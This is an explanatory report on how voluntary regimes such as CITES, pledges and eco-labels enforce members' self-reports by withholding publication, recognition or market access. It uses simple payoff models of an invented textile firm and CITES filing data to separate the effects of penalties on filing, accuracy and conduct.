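# Enforcing Self-Reports in Voluntary Regimes by Withholding Publication, Recognition or Access

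## What does it mean to enforce a self-report by withholding something?

In November 2023 the standing committee of CITES, the international treaty on trade in endangered animals and plants, found that Somalia had sent no annual trade reports for three consecutive years and gave it 60 days to send them. Somalia sent none, and on 12 January 2024 the treaty's secretariat advised all other member countries not to authorise commercial trade with Somalia in species listed by the treaty.

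CITES's *Recommendation to suspend trade for non-submission of annual reports* (2024) advised other members to withhold something Somalia might want, a legal market for its wildlife, until it submitted its reports. That was the entire penalty, with no fine or court case.

Many treaties, industry codes and public pledges are voluntary regimes, sets of rules that members join by choice and can leave. Most rely on self-reports, which are members' own accounts of whether they have done what they undertook to do. Simmons and Creamer (2019) note in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, a study of the Convention against Torture, that many international agreements rely predominantly on self-reporting. Inspectors cost money, and states and companies often refuse to let them in. The organisers seldom have police or courts to call on, but they may control something that members value, such as a place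 on a list, the use of a logo, a vote or access to a market.

### Why treaties count as voluntary

A treaty is binding law, but it is voluntary in the sense that no state has to join, and most treaties let members leave instead of complying. The penalties are also often less binding than the duties. In CITES, the treaty itself requires an annual report, but the trade suspension rests on a later resolution, in which the member states only "recommend" that others stop trading. Christina Voigt, a law professor in Oslo, and John Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat, stress that such resolutions do not bind anyone and that the compliance guidelines work largely through goodwill. According to former staff, Switzerland, the treaty's official depositary, often questioned the legal basis for the sanctions.

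A country that leaves a treaty may still have to meet its requirements. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) point out in *Outcasting* that a country outside CITES can trade in listed species with a member only if it presents documents equivalent to those that members need.

Hathaway and Shapiro, of Yale Law School, use "outcasting" to mean enforcement that denies rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership. They developed the idea to answer the old objection that international law cannot be real law because no police force enforces it. They argue that exclusion is also coercion, and that legal systems without police, such as those of medieval Iceland and the medieval Church, relied on it for centuries.

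Two parts of their analysis matter for self-reports, and the first concerns what to withhold. In some regimes members can answer a breach in kind, as when one country raises a tariff and its partner raises one back. That wouldn't make sense in wildlife protection, because killing more of a species in retaliation doesn't protect it. The same problem applies to missing reports. If one member stops reporting, the others gain nothing by also stopping, so they have to penalize it by withholding some other benefit.

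Outcasting is usually left to the other members, who lose trade themselves when they do it. Hathaway and Shapiro therefore expect compulsory sanctions to work better, on the whole, than optional ones, though compulsory sanctions need more political agreement. The United Nations arms embargo on South Africa was optional from 1963 and became compulsory only in 1977. Hathaway and Shapiro also concede that outcasting works only where there are benefits to deny, and that it favours the powerful over the weak. The CITES record fits that last point. When Voigt and Scanlon wrote for the treaty's fiftieth anniversary, 31 recommendations to suspend trade were in force on various grounds, all against developing states. Unequal treatment could produce that pattern, but so could wildlife offices with too few staff to compile a report.

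### The levers, from weakest to strongest

What members stand to lose varies a good deal in weight. From lightest to heaviest, the levers run roughly as follows.

- Naming a member that has not reported. The compliance committee of the Paris climate agreement can, as a last resort, publish findings of fact about a country that has not supplied the information it owes.
- Refusing publication. Since 2005 leading medical journals have turned away clinical trials whose investigators did not enter them in a public register before enrolling patients.
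- Removing a listing or logo. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts the reports that AI developers file under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, and can take a developer off the public list if more than a year passes without a new one.
- Suspending votes or other membership rights. A state that refuses to carry out a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights can, in an extreme case, lose its membership of the Council of Europe.
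- Cutting off trade or funds. A country that breaks the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, can lose the right to trade in the controlled chemicals with the other parties.
- Fining the member under a separate law. In the United States a 2007 statute allows the government to fine the sponsor of a clinical trial for failing to post required results.

Withheld recognition means refusing or removing a listing, label, logo or certificate that shows a member is in good standing. Its most common form is delisting, which means removing a member from the public list of participants. An access sanction cuts a member off from a market, funds, a trading system or a supply because it failed to comply. A legal backstop, such as the statute in the last example, is a binding law that applies whether or not an organisation takes part in the voluntary scheme. A reputational sanction is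 a loss caused by what customers, investors, staff or governments think after a failure becomes public. It can follow any of the other penalties, and it is the only penalty when the organisers can do no more than publish a name.

The ranking holds for a typical member but can reverse for a particular one. A food company that relies on an ethical label to sell its products may fear losing the label more than a modest fine. Conversely, Afghanistan came under a CITES trade suspension for missing reports in May 2013 and was still under it more than a decade later, according to CITES's *Submission of Annual Reports* (2025). The suspension looks severe on paper but has not brought Afghanistan into compliance, either because the lost trade is worth little to the country or because its government has been unable to compile the reports.

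### Filing, accuracy and conduct

Withholding publication, recognition or access can change whether a member submits a report (filing), whether the report is true (accuracy), and whether the member behaves better (conduct). People who run or praise a scheme often present evidence of filing as if it also proved accuracy and better conduct.

An invented company, Harrow Dyes, signs a pledge under which textile firms promise to halve the solvent they release into rivers within five years and to report the tonnage every March. The organisers strike off any firm that misses a report. Harrow releases 80 tonnes a year when it joins. It files on time every year, and its fifth report gives 40 tonnes, a figure its engineers calculated from the specifications of a new filter. But the plant manager switched the filter off in the second year to save electricity, so the river still receives 80 tonnes a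 year.

The organisers can truthfully announce that Harrow has a perfect reporting record, and the threat of delisting may well be the reason. But the report is wrong by half, and the river is no cleaner. If Harrow had reported the true figure of 80 tonnes, the report would have been accurate but the river would be just as polluted. A competitor that cleaned up its outflow but never sent in a form would have lost its listing.

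Penalties are tied to filing because a late report is easy to see, while showing that a report is false takes measurements, a leak or an audit. CITES lifts its suspensions when the missing reports arrive. The OECD secretariat checks that a developer is based in an eligible country, that every question has an answer and that the links work. It does not verify the substance of the answers, although a developer can lose its listing if false information later comes to light.

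Filing can still be useful. A journalist, a rival or a former employee can contradict a public report, so Harrow's figure of 40 tonnes could one day embarrass it in a way that silence would not. But this benefit depends on what other people do with the report, and claiming it requires separate evidence that they will act.

### Members differ before they join

If members of a regime behave better than outsiders, the regime may have improved them, or it may have attracted those who were already behaving well. A difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined is called a selection effect.

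The best-known dispute over this problem concerns a currency rule. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. The Fund doesn't reward states directly for signing or punish them for staying out. Data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 seem to show that the rule was a great success. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (about 26%), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (about 76%) for non-signatories. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons allowed for measurable differences between the two groups and still found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

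Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that the share of signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the last four years before they signed. After she controlled for measurable differences, countries in those years were statistically indistinguishable from countries that had already signed. This is not surprising, since Fund officials urged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. The sick take it and the healthy decline, so comparing the two groups doesn't reliably measure the drug's effect. She also suspected causes that no dataset records, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. After adjusting for these with a statistical model, she concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

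Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both screen and constrain. In their view, normally only governments that intend to comply will sign, but once they have staked their reputation, they will try harder than others to keep their word when times are bad. Reforms made before signing may also be an effect of the treaty, because a government that plans to sign has a reason to prepare. Simmons and Hopkins also found technical faults in von Stein's model. When they removed only its correction for hidden selection, the estimated effect for countries one year past their last restriction rose from about 13 points to just about 16. Most of the gap between her result and the original 27 therefore came from other modelling choices, above all the treatment of time. When they matched signatories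 with similar non-signatories, they got an effect close to the original one.

Matching corrects only for traits that someone has measured, so the reply doesn't resolve von Stein's worry about political will. But neither side defends the raw gap of 50 points, and the adjusted estimates for recent restrictors are roughly half that or less. For pledges and codes, this means that a simple comparison of members with non-members is close to useless, and it can err in either direction. Like a drug taken only by sick people, a pledge that draws in companies already criticized for bad conduct will look worse than it is.

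### Threats that nobody has to carry out

A threat is credible if the target expects others to carry it out and would find the penalty worse than complying. A member that faces a credible threat and can comply does so early, and no penalty follows. The members that end up under sanctions are mostly those that do not care, cannot comply, or doubted that anyone would act. The usual way to judge a penalty is to count how often someone imposed it and how often the target then gave in, but this gives the wrong answer for threats because it leaves out the members that complied early.

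The most detailed research on enforcement by withholding concerns economic sanctions between states. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) argued that most successful coercion should end with sanctions threatened but not imposed, and found strong statistical support for this in disputes over economic and regulatory matters. Lacy and Niou reached the same conclusion with a formal model. The pattern also appears in nuclear policy. Congress made the American threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s by writing it into law. According to *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014), sanctions from then on deterred states that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but failed to halt programmes already under way. The only governments left to punish were insulated and inward-looking, and sanctions rarely work against such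 governments.

How threats produce this result is less certain. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, accept that sanctions often succeed at the threat stage, while imposed sanctions succeed in only around 30% of cases. The standard explanation is bargaining, in which each side weighs what the dispute is worth to the other and how much sanctions would hurt it. Morgan and Kobayashi tested predictions drawn from this explanation and found no support for them. There is therefore good evidence that counts of imposed sanctions understate the effect of threats, but much weaker evidence about how targets decide to respond.

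The CITES round that included Somalia shows how far the counts can diverge. The committee threatened eleven countries in November 2023. Eight filed within the 60 days and three were suspended, but two of those three had sent their reports by the end of February 2024, so ten of the eleven filed. A year later, the list of suspensions for missing reports had five countries on it, all of which had still not filed despite the penalty. One of them, Sao Tome and Principe, eventually filed, and CITES's *Withdrawal of recommendation to suspend trade for non-submission of annual reports* (2025) ended a suspension that had lasted almost three years.

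A count of zero new penalties is even harder to interpret. In 2018 the CITES secretariat announced that, for the first time, its records showed no country with three consecutive years of missing reports, so there was no new defaulter to punish. But a scheme that never punishes anyone would also have no new penalties. Telling the two cases apart requires filing figures from before and after the threat, and preferably also from members who never faced it. Even the ten-out-of-eleven result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the secretariat sent the countries reminders after the committee met, and some may have needed only the reminder.

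## Why would losing recognition change what a member does?

A member at risk of losing recognition has to compare the value of that recognition with the cost of keeping it. A small model makes the comparison exact. The member in this model is Harrow Dyes, the invented textile firm that switched off its solvent filter.

Let B be the yearly value of recognition to Harrow, r the cost of preparing and filing the report, and k the cost of the promised conduct, which here is the electricity for the filter. All three are in the same unit, such as tens of thousands of dollars. Let p be the probability that someone catches a false report and the organisers then withdraw recognition. Harrow has three options.

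- It can run the filter and report truthfully, which pays B − r − k.
- It can switch the filter off and file a false report. It then keeps its recognition with probability 1 − p, so this pays (1 − p)B − r on average.
- It can leave the scheme, which pays 0.

Honest compliance beats lying only if running the filter costs less than the recognition a liar can expect to lose (k < pB). The filing cost, r, doesn't affect this comparison because honest and dishonest members both pay it. Honest compliance beats leaving only if the filing and filter costs together are less than the value of recognition (r + k < B). The table sets B at 10 and r at 2.

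| Cost of conduct (k) | Chance that a liar loses recognition (p) | Honest compliance | False report | Leaving | Harrow's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | False report |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Honest compliance |
| 9 | 0.2 | −1 | 6 | 0 | False report |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Leaving |

When the filter costs 4, honesty is Harrow's best choice once p passes 0.4. When it costs 9, honesty is never the best choice, because the filter and the form together cost 11 and recognition is worth only 10. Harrow then lies if p is below 0.8 and leaves if it is above. Organisers who tighten the auditing of a demanding pledge may therefore lose members without making any river cleaner, although their list becomes more accurate.

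A member that lies in its report loses recognition only if someone discovers the falsehood and the organisers act on it. If auditors catch half of all false reports but the organisers expel only two in five of the firms caught, p, the probability that a lie leads to expulsion, is 0.2. Organisers who depend on membership fees, or who would find an expulsion embarrassing, have reasons not to act, and members can work that out.

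Organisers can spot a missing report without investigating. Suppose Harrow stays on the list but sends nothing, and the organisers strike off silent firms with probability q. Silence is then worth (1 − q)B to Harrow. A false report is worth 6 when p is 0.2, so Harrow prefers filing one to staying silent once q exceeds 0.4. Since q is much easier to raise than p, the same threat of delisting can bring in a full set of reports, many of them false. Likewise, the reports that CITES obtained by threatening suspensions were evidence about q but provided little evidence about p.

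### Penalties that reach those who leave

So far, Harrow loses only recognition by leaving. Now suppose a legal backstop fines any firm 3 for running without a filter. Suppose also that inspectors always catch an outsider, but catch a member with a false report only when the scheme does.

With k at 9 and p at 0.9, leaving now yields −3 and lying −3.7, while honest compliance still yields −1. Harrow therefore runs the filter, though it would have been better off with neither the scheme nor the law. With a fine of F, the two conditions for honesty become k < p(B + F) and r + k < B + F. The law makes both conditions easier to meet, but detection is still necessary, because at p = 0.5 a false report yields 1.5 and Harrow goes back to lying.

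A penalty that falls only on outsiders, such as a trade barrier against non-members, can lead a member to stay and lie instead of leaving. Suppose the barrier lowers the payoff from leaving to −3, with k still at 9 and p at 0.85. Honest compliance yields −1 and a false report yields −0.5, so Harrow, which would have left without the barrier, stays and reports falsely. It would comply honestly only if p were above 0.9.

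### Why owning up has to cost less than being caught

Harrow could also leave the filter off and admit it. If the organisers remove every firm that admits a failure, admitting it is worth −2 to Harrow, which is worse than leaving the scheme or telling any lie that might succeed. Forgiving every admission would raise that value to 8, but then no firm would have a reason to run its filter.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that examines people at random and penalises the violators it finds. A violator who stays silent faces an expected penalty equal to the full penalty multiplied by the chance of examination, and will report only if the penalty for reporting is no higher than that. With a one-in-five chance of examination and a fine of 100, the fine for reporting can be at most 20. If the authority sets it at exactly 20,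 the same people break the rule as before, because their expected fine is unchanged, but the authority no longer has to examine those who have reported. Kaplow and Shavell prove that any scheme with some checking and no self-reporting can be replaced by a cheaper one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to Harrow. Let a be the loss for admitting a failure, perhaps a published warning or a year on probation. Admission beats lying if a < pB, and compliance beats admission if k < a. With k at 4 and p at 0.5, a penalty of 4.5 meets both conditions, since compliance leaves Harrow with 4, admission with 3.5 and lying with 3. A penalty of 3 would be too lenient, because Harrow would end up with 5 by leaving the filter off and admitting it. If p falls to 0.2, the penalty would have to be both above 4 and below 2, so the organisers can't get Harrow to run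 the filter. They can still get a true report of the dirty river by keeping the penalty below 2, since a harsher one would lead Harrow to lie.

Kaplow and Shavell give three explanations for why people who should report stay silent. They thought that real authorities often offer too small a discount for coming forward. They also thought that some people underestimate the risk or don't know they have broken a rule, as when a firm is unaware that a chemical it uses is regulated, and that others know from their own circumstances that nobody is likely to find out. Voluntary schemes have a further handicap because, without a law behind them, they can take away only B, the benefit they give the member. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the best penalty for those caught is the largest one possible, up to everything the violator owns, because a larger penalty allows fewer examinations.

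### When readers treat silence as bad news

Part of the value of recognition comes from what outsiders conclude when a report is missing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with no competitors could gain by keeping quiet about quality. In Grossman's example, a box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller announces at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have announced at least seven and charged more. If the seller announces nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the announcement, the seller does best by disclosing everything.

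Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same for a salesman who can conceal facts but can't misstate them, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose five textile firms have cut their solvent use by 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 tonnes, and each earns one unit for every tonne that customers believe it has cut. If all five stay silent, customers credit each with the average, 20. The best firm therefore gains by publishing its figure. The average for the four silent firms then drops to 15, so the firm with 30 publishes too. This continues, without any penalty, until only the firm that has cut nothing is silent. Delisting relies on the same reasoning, because it puts a firm back among the silent ones, which customers assume have cut nothing.

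The result depends on demanding conditions, including that publishing is nearly free. If publishing costs 6 units, the three best firms still do it. But the firm with 10 tonnes would gain only 5 units by distinguishing itself from the firm with none, so neither publishes and customers can't tell them apart.

Readers must also know that the member has the information. When a firm reports nothing, they can't tell whether it never measured its outflow or got an embarrassing figure. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) shows that full disclosure breaks down once the audience is unsure whether the sender knows the answer. Organisers can reduce this doubt by requiring every member to measure the same quantity by the same date and by publishing a blank where a figure is missing.

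Readers' limited attention also matters. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A member can do the same in a long report on topics it chooses, but a short fixed questionnaire removes most of that opportunity.

Members can stay silent even when readers are attentive, if those readers would use full information against every member. For example, a regulator might set each firm's limit at the strictest level its report shows it can bear. No firm would then gain by reporting in full, so all of them could stay silent.

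Self-reports most often violate the condition that nobody can lie. Grossman assumed that anyone could check a statement afterwards at no cost, as a buyer can count apples. Members' claims about their own conduct are seldom that easy to check, and where p is low a firm can report any figure it likes. For qualities that are hard to verify, Grossman proposed a warranty. A buyer can't inspect how a car was built but can see it break down, so a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns in full reveals that the car is poor. The equivalent for a pledge, which few schemes use, would be a deposit that the member forfeits after a visible failure, such as a fish kill downstream.

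### Why lax members dilute a label

Customers usually see a logo and know little about the firm behind it, so the value of recognition to one member depends on how the others behave. The economist James Buchanan provided a basis for analysing this in 1965 with a theory of clubs, which are groups that share a good and can exclude outsiders. In a swimming club, each new member helps to pay for the pool but also makes it more crowded, so the club has a best size.

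The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash applied the idea to voluntary environmental programmes. Firms can share a programme's good name without leaving less of it for others, unlike a pool, which gets crowded. But the name loses value when members take the credit without doing the work. Potoski and Prakash therefore judge programmes largely by whether they have outside audits, publish the results and punish shirkers.

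In the model, dilution can do damage quickly. Suppose the label is worth 10 when every member keeps the pledge, and its value falls in proportion to the share that do. Take k = 4 and p = 0.5, a case in which Harrow was honest. Honesty requires pB to exceed 4, so the label must be worth more than 8. Once more than a fifth of the members are lax, the rest no longer have enough reason to be honest. At 70% honest, the label is worth 7, and honest compliance yields 1 while a false report yields 1.5. Each honest firm that stops keeping the pledge lowers the label's value further, and once it falls below 4, even a false report isn't worth filing.

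A real label wouldn't lose value in such a straight line, since customers may take years to notice. Still, honest members in the example have a selfish reason to want lax ones expelled. The organisers may prefer to keep them, because a longer list of members looks more impressive and brings in more fees. That conflict matters most in schemes that aim to enrol an entire industry or thousands of companies, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the United Nations Global Compact.

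### What a state's reputation is worth

Governments need other governments to accept their promises. *How International Law Works* (2008), by the law professor Andrew Guzman, presents a general theory of compliance based on reputation, retaliation and reciprocity. When a state breaks a promise, other states trust its next one less, so it has to offer more to get the same deal. A state may therefore keep an inconvenient promise to protect the value of future ones.

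The model treats reputation as an extra loss, R, for a member caught lying, so the member does better by being honest if k < p(B + R). With B at 10, k at 4 and R at 5, p must exceed about 0.27, compared with 0.4 without R. But a member that withdraws lawfully has broken no promise and may avoid this loss. With k at 9, reputation makes lying less attractive but does nothing to keep the member in the regime.

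George Downs and Michael Jones questioned in 2002 how large R is. They argued that a state has several reputations. When other governments see it break an agreement, they lower their expectations mainly for agreements that the state values no more than the broken one and that become burdensome for similar reasons. A country that neglects its wildlife reports can remain a trusted borrower or military ally.

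Rachel Brewster, another law professor, added in 2009 that the governments making these decisions get replaced. A leader who expects to lose office next year gains from the breach now and leaves most of the damage to a successor. Other countries also may not hold the successor responsible for what the last government did.

Guzman's mechanism is plausible where the stakes are large and partners are watching. The objections seem stronger for self-reports, because a late annual report is weak evidence of whether a government will keep its other commitments. Investors and International Monetary Fund officials had reason to watch closely whether a country kept the Fund's currency rule, but few people follow a country's wildlife reports that closely.

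### Members that cannot comply

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that a breach is usually not a choice, as this report has treated it so far. They assume that states tend to keep their treaties, but admit that nobody can prove this because nobody knows how to count compliance. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait, but it also respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia every day. They find the assumption reasonable because states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials save effort by following an existing rule, and most governments feel some obligation to comply.

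When states do fall short of a treaty, Chayes and Chayes see three causes as more common than defiance. The first is unclear treaty language. World trade rules forbade import quotas, for instance, but it was unclear whether they also forbade the Nixon administration from accepting a "voluntary" limit that Japanese steelmakers placed on their own sales. The second is time, since some of the changes a treaty requires take years. The third is that many governments lack the means to comply. A state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, technicians and money.

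Evidence that some members lack the capacity to report comes from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Four years after states signed it, only about half the members had fully met their duty to report their yearly consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. The parties set up a group of experts, who found that most of the countries that had not reported were developing ones that couldn't do so without technical help.

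In the model, r for such a country might be 12 instead of 2. The country won't report to keep a benefit worth 10, even if it is certain to lose the benefit otherwise, but it might report if a training course brings r down to 3. Chayes and Chayes and others in the managerial school therefore favour technical aid, clearer rules and open discussion of failures. They consider sanctions costly and hard to organise, and doubt that they work.

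Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied on behalf of what became known as the enforcement school. They accept that compliance is generally high and punishment rare, but dispute what follows from this. They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears few wrong notes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely write ones they expect to break. This selection effect concerns which promises states make, whereas von Stein's concerned which states become members.

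Downs and colleagues measure the difficulty of a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%, and if one cheats on an agreed cut, the other suspends the deal for a time. A 5% cut needs a threat of only two periods of suspension. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Under the payoffs they assumed, even the threat of suspending the deal forever can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. As in Harrow's case, a cheat must expect to lose at least as much as cheating gains.

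Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, and they cite economists who thought the treaty mainly codified what polluters were already willing to do. On this reading, good compliance in the treaty's early years is weak evidence that threats are unnecessary. But that doesn't undermine the finding on missing reports, because a country can lack the staff to fill in a form even when the treaty requires little else.

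Their most useful case for enforcement by withholding concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. A new agreement in 1978 required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Almost all owners complied, even though the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. Members of the managerial school had cited this success as an example of transparency. Downs and colleagues stress that a port could detain or turn away a tanker without the right certificate, and that a single day's detention cost the operator some $20,000, far more than a typical fine. In the model, the tanks raise p because an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge on the open sea, and the loss of access to ports makes B large. We can't tell from this case how much each contributed, because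 the two changes came together.

Downs and colleagues concede that nobody can directly observe how strongly states are tempted to cheat, so the two readings of high compliance are hard to tell apart. They also accept that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have increased cooperation more than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They suggest that a regime might set stricter rules for fewer members by admitting only states that will seldom need to break them. This is again a choice between having many members and having a valuable label, and they say they don't know whether regimes have to make it.

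Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, argues that the two schools are wrong to treat their remedies as rivals, because combining them works better than using either alone. He bases this on the European Union's record and a comparison with regimes in trade, the environment and human rights. In the Union, he finds that both temptation and incapacity cause breaches, and the institutions start with money, extra time and guidance on unclear rules before moving to legal proceedings and finally sanctions. The Union is an unusually favourable case, since it has a permanent prosecutor in the European Commission and its own court, and few voluntary regimes have either.

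The arithmetic still supports the combination. With k at 9, no threat within the scheme could make Harrow honest. If the organisers help it buy a more efficient filter and k falls to 5, a p of 0.6 is enough, because honest compliance is then worth 3 to Harrow and a false report 2. Giving help first also makes a missing report easier to interpret. Readers may excuse a member that has never had the staff or equipment to measure anything, but if it has accepted both and still sends no report, they have much better grounds to suspect it is hiding something.

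## Do countries file reports when trade depends on it?

CITES asks its members for several kinds of report but punishes them only for missing the annual trade report, so filing with and without the threat of punishment can be compared under a single treaty. Listed animals and plants may cross a border only with the right papers, and each government records the permits it handles. Once a year it sends this record to the secretariat in Geneva, which adds it to the statistics on world trade in each species.

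Each calendar year's report is due on 31 October of the following year. A country faces no penalty for missing one deadline, or two in a row. If it misses a third in a row without "adequate justification", the secretariat reports it to the Standing Committee, a group of member governments that oversees the treaty between full conferences. If the committee agrees that the country is in default, the country has 60 days to send the missing reports. If it doesn't, the secretariat recommends that all other members stop trading with it in listed species. The secretariat withdraws the recommendation when the reports arrive, without another vote.

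Importing countries enforce the suspensions. In a case about missing wildlife laws, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2008) told traders that it considered commercial export permits from the countries concerned invalid and would not allow commercial shipments of listed species to those countries either. A suspension over missing reports covers more than commercial trade. The secretariat's papers had proposed stopping only commercial trade, but according to CITES's *Summary record* (2025), it told the committee in February 2025 that the rule covers all trade in listed species, which would include a museum's specimens or an exchange between zoos.

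### What the threat brings in

Ten of the eleven countries threatened with suspension in November 2023 filed their reports, two of them only after their suspensions had begun. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines sent its reports on the day its suspension took effect, and the secretariat lifted it that day. Brunei filed its reports six weeks later.

CITES records show that the November 2017 round went much the same way. The committee found five countries in default. Brunei and Equatorial Guinea filed within the 60 days, Saint Vincent nine days after its suspension began, and Dominica after three and a half months. Djibouti did not file and was still under suspension in February 2025. After 14 of the 16 findings of default in the two rounds, the country filed its missing reports within about six months.

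The 2017 threat got four countries to clear their backlogs of reports, but three of them did not then file every year. Brunei, Equatorial Guinea and Saint Vincent were all in default again in November 2023, meaning each had missed at least three more reports in a row.

Only three consecutive missing reports trigger a suspension, so a government that filed every third report would never face one, although two thirds of its data would be missing. In early 2025 Burundi still owed its reports for 2018 and 2022, and CITES took no action because Burundi had not missed three years in a row. Countries that wait for the threat of a suspension before filing also deliver old figures, which are less useful for judging whether current trade is harming a species.

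Defaults do not appear to be dying out. In early 2016, 14 members had 60 days to send their annual reports or face sanctions, according to Save the Elephants' *CITES committee deploys trade bans, eyes September meet*. The CITES committee found five members in default in 2017 and 11 in 2023, and the secretariat listed seven more for the February 2025 meeting.

In 2018, the committee could be told for the first time that no country was three years behind, largely because of when it met. The announcement covered the reports for 2015, 2016 and 2017, but the committee met in the first week of October and the 2017 reports were not due until the end of that month, so no country could yet have missed all three deadlines. Thirteen had missed the first two, including Somalia, Mali and Samoa, which all appeared on later lists of defaulters. Afghanistan, Grenada and Djibouti were also still under suspensions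 imposed in earlier rounds.

The seven countries listed for February 2025 were the Bahamas, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Malawi, Mali, Paraguay and Samoa. Malawi, Mali and Paraguay filed before the committee discussed them. New Zealand said on Samoa's behalf that staff changes had left the country short of technical capacity and that its reports would follow shortly. The committee then told the secretariat to check six countries and to recommend a suspension for any still in default after 60 days, which put the deadline in early April. The six included Malawi and Mali, although the secretariat had just reported that both had filed.

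Members have reason to believe that the committee will do what it says. At the same meeting, Oman asked the committee to lift its suspension for lacking a proper wildlife law. Oman had passed the law in October 2024 but not yet the accompanying regulations, and it said the loss of trade was hurting healthcare and other sectors. Kuwait, speaking for the Asian members, backed the request, as did China, Brazil and several Gulf states. The committee refused by seven votes to five. Several opponents argued that lifting the suspension early would be unfair to other countries in the same position.

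### One threat among three reports

None of this shows how many countries would have filed without the threat. The best available evidence comes from two other reports that CITES members owe. The illegal trade report lists each year's seizures of smuggled wildlife. The implementation report, due before each full conference, is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, export quotas and training. CITES's *Reporting requirements and submission of information* sets out the consequences of not filing each report. Filing figures come from *Analysis of CITES Annual Illegal Trade Reports* (Shadbolt, 2022), a study by the United Nations crime office, and from CITES (2025).

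| Report | Basis | Consequence of not filing | Share filed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade report | Treaty text | Trade suspension after three missed years | 77% for 2016 to 2020 |
| Illegal trade report | Resolution, first due in 2017 | None, though the report is mandatory | 39% for 2016 to 2020 |
| Implementation report | Treaty text | No measures taken so far | 62 of 184 members (34%) in the 2021 format |

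The gap in filing rates between the two annual reports is 38 percentage points, and it has lasted. By late November 2023, members had filed 153 trade reports for 2021 but only 83 illegal trade reports. For 2022, whose reports had been due three weeks earlier, they had filed 125 and 65. The same countries owe both reports, so the gap can't come from a difference between members and outsiders, though it could come from differences between the reports themselves.

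Shadbolt stresses the reports' ages. Governments have had more than 40 years to learn how to compile the trade report, while the first illegal trade report covered 2016. But if inexperience were the main obstacle, filing of illegal trade reports should have improved as officials got used to the form, and it hardly has. Members sent 69 reports for 2016, 66 for 2020 (counted two weeks after the deadline) and 65 for 2022 (counted three weeks after the deadline). The filing rate for the implementation report is also hard to explain by inexperience. The same treaty article requires both it and the trade report, so governments have had just as long to get used to the duty, yet only about a third of members filed it in the 2021 format.

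A better rival explanation is that the illegal trade report takes more effort. A wildlife office can compile the trade report largely from permits it issued. For the illegal trade report, it needs figures from customs, the police and sometimes local governments, and Shadbolt notes that some wildlife offices are badly placed to ask for them. A country that seized nothing may also see no point in reporting. European members filed 70% of their illegal trade reports, helped by the European Union, which collected the data from its member states. African members filed 24%, and members in Central and South America and the Caribbean filed 15%.

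Poverty can explain only part of the gap. Of the 62 countries that sent the implementation report, 77% had a high or very high score on the United Nations index of human development, compared with 62.5% of all members. Roughly 48 of 115 better-off members (about 42%) therefore filed, compared with 14 of 69 poorer ones (about 20%). Poorer countries file less, as the managerial school would expect, but more than half of the better-off members also failed to send the report, and they faced no penalty for missing it.

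The threat probably explains part of the 38-point gap, but the gap is more likely to overstate the threat's effect than to understate it. The trade report is older and easier than the others, and it may also draw staff away from them, because an official with time for only one form will choose the one that keeps trade open. To that extent, the penalty shifts effort from one report to another, and a treaty that attached penalties to all three might gain less than the comparison suggests.

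CITES has chosen to help countries file the illegal trade report rather than penalize those that don't, although testing a penalty would be informative. In February 2025 it invited members to webinars on how to compile the report (CITES 2025). Under a conference decision that December, published as CITES's *Annual illegal trade reports*, the secretariat is to keep working on submission rates if it can find outside money. A clear rise in filing over the next few years would therefore be evidence that assistance works without threats.

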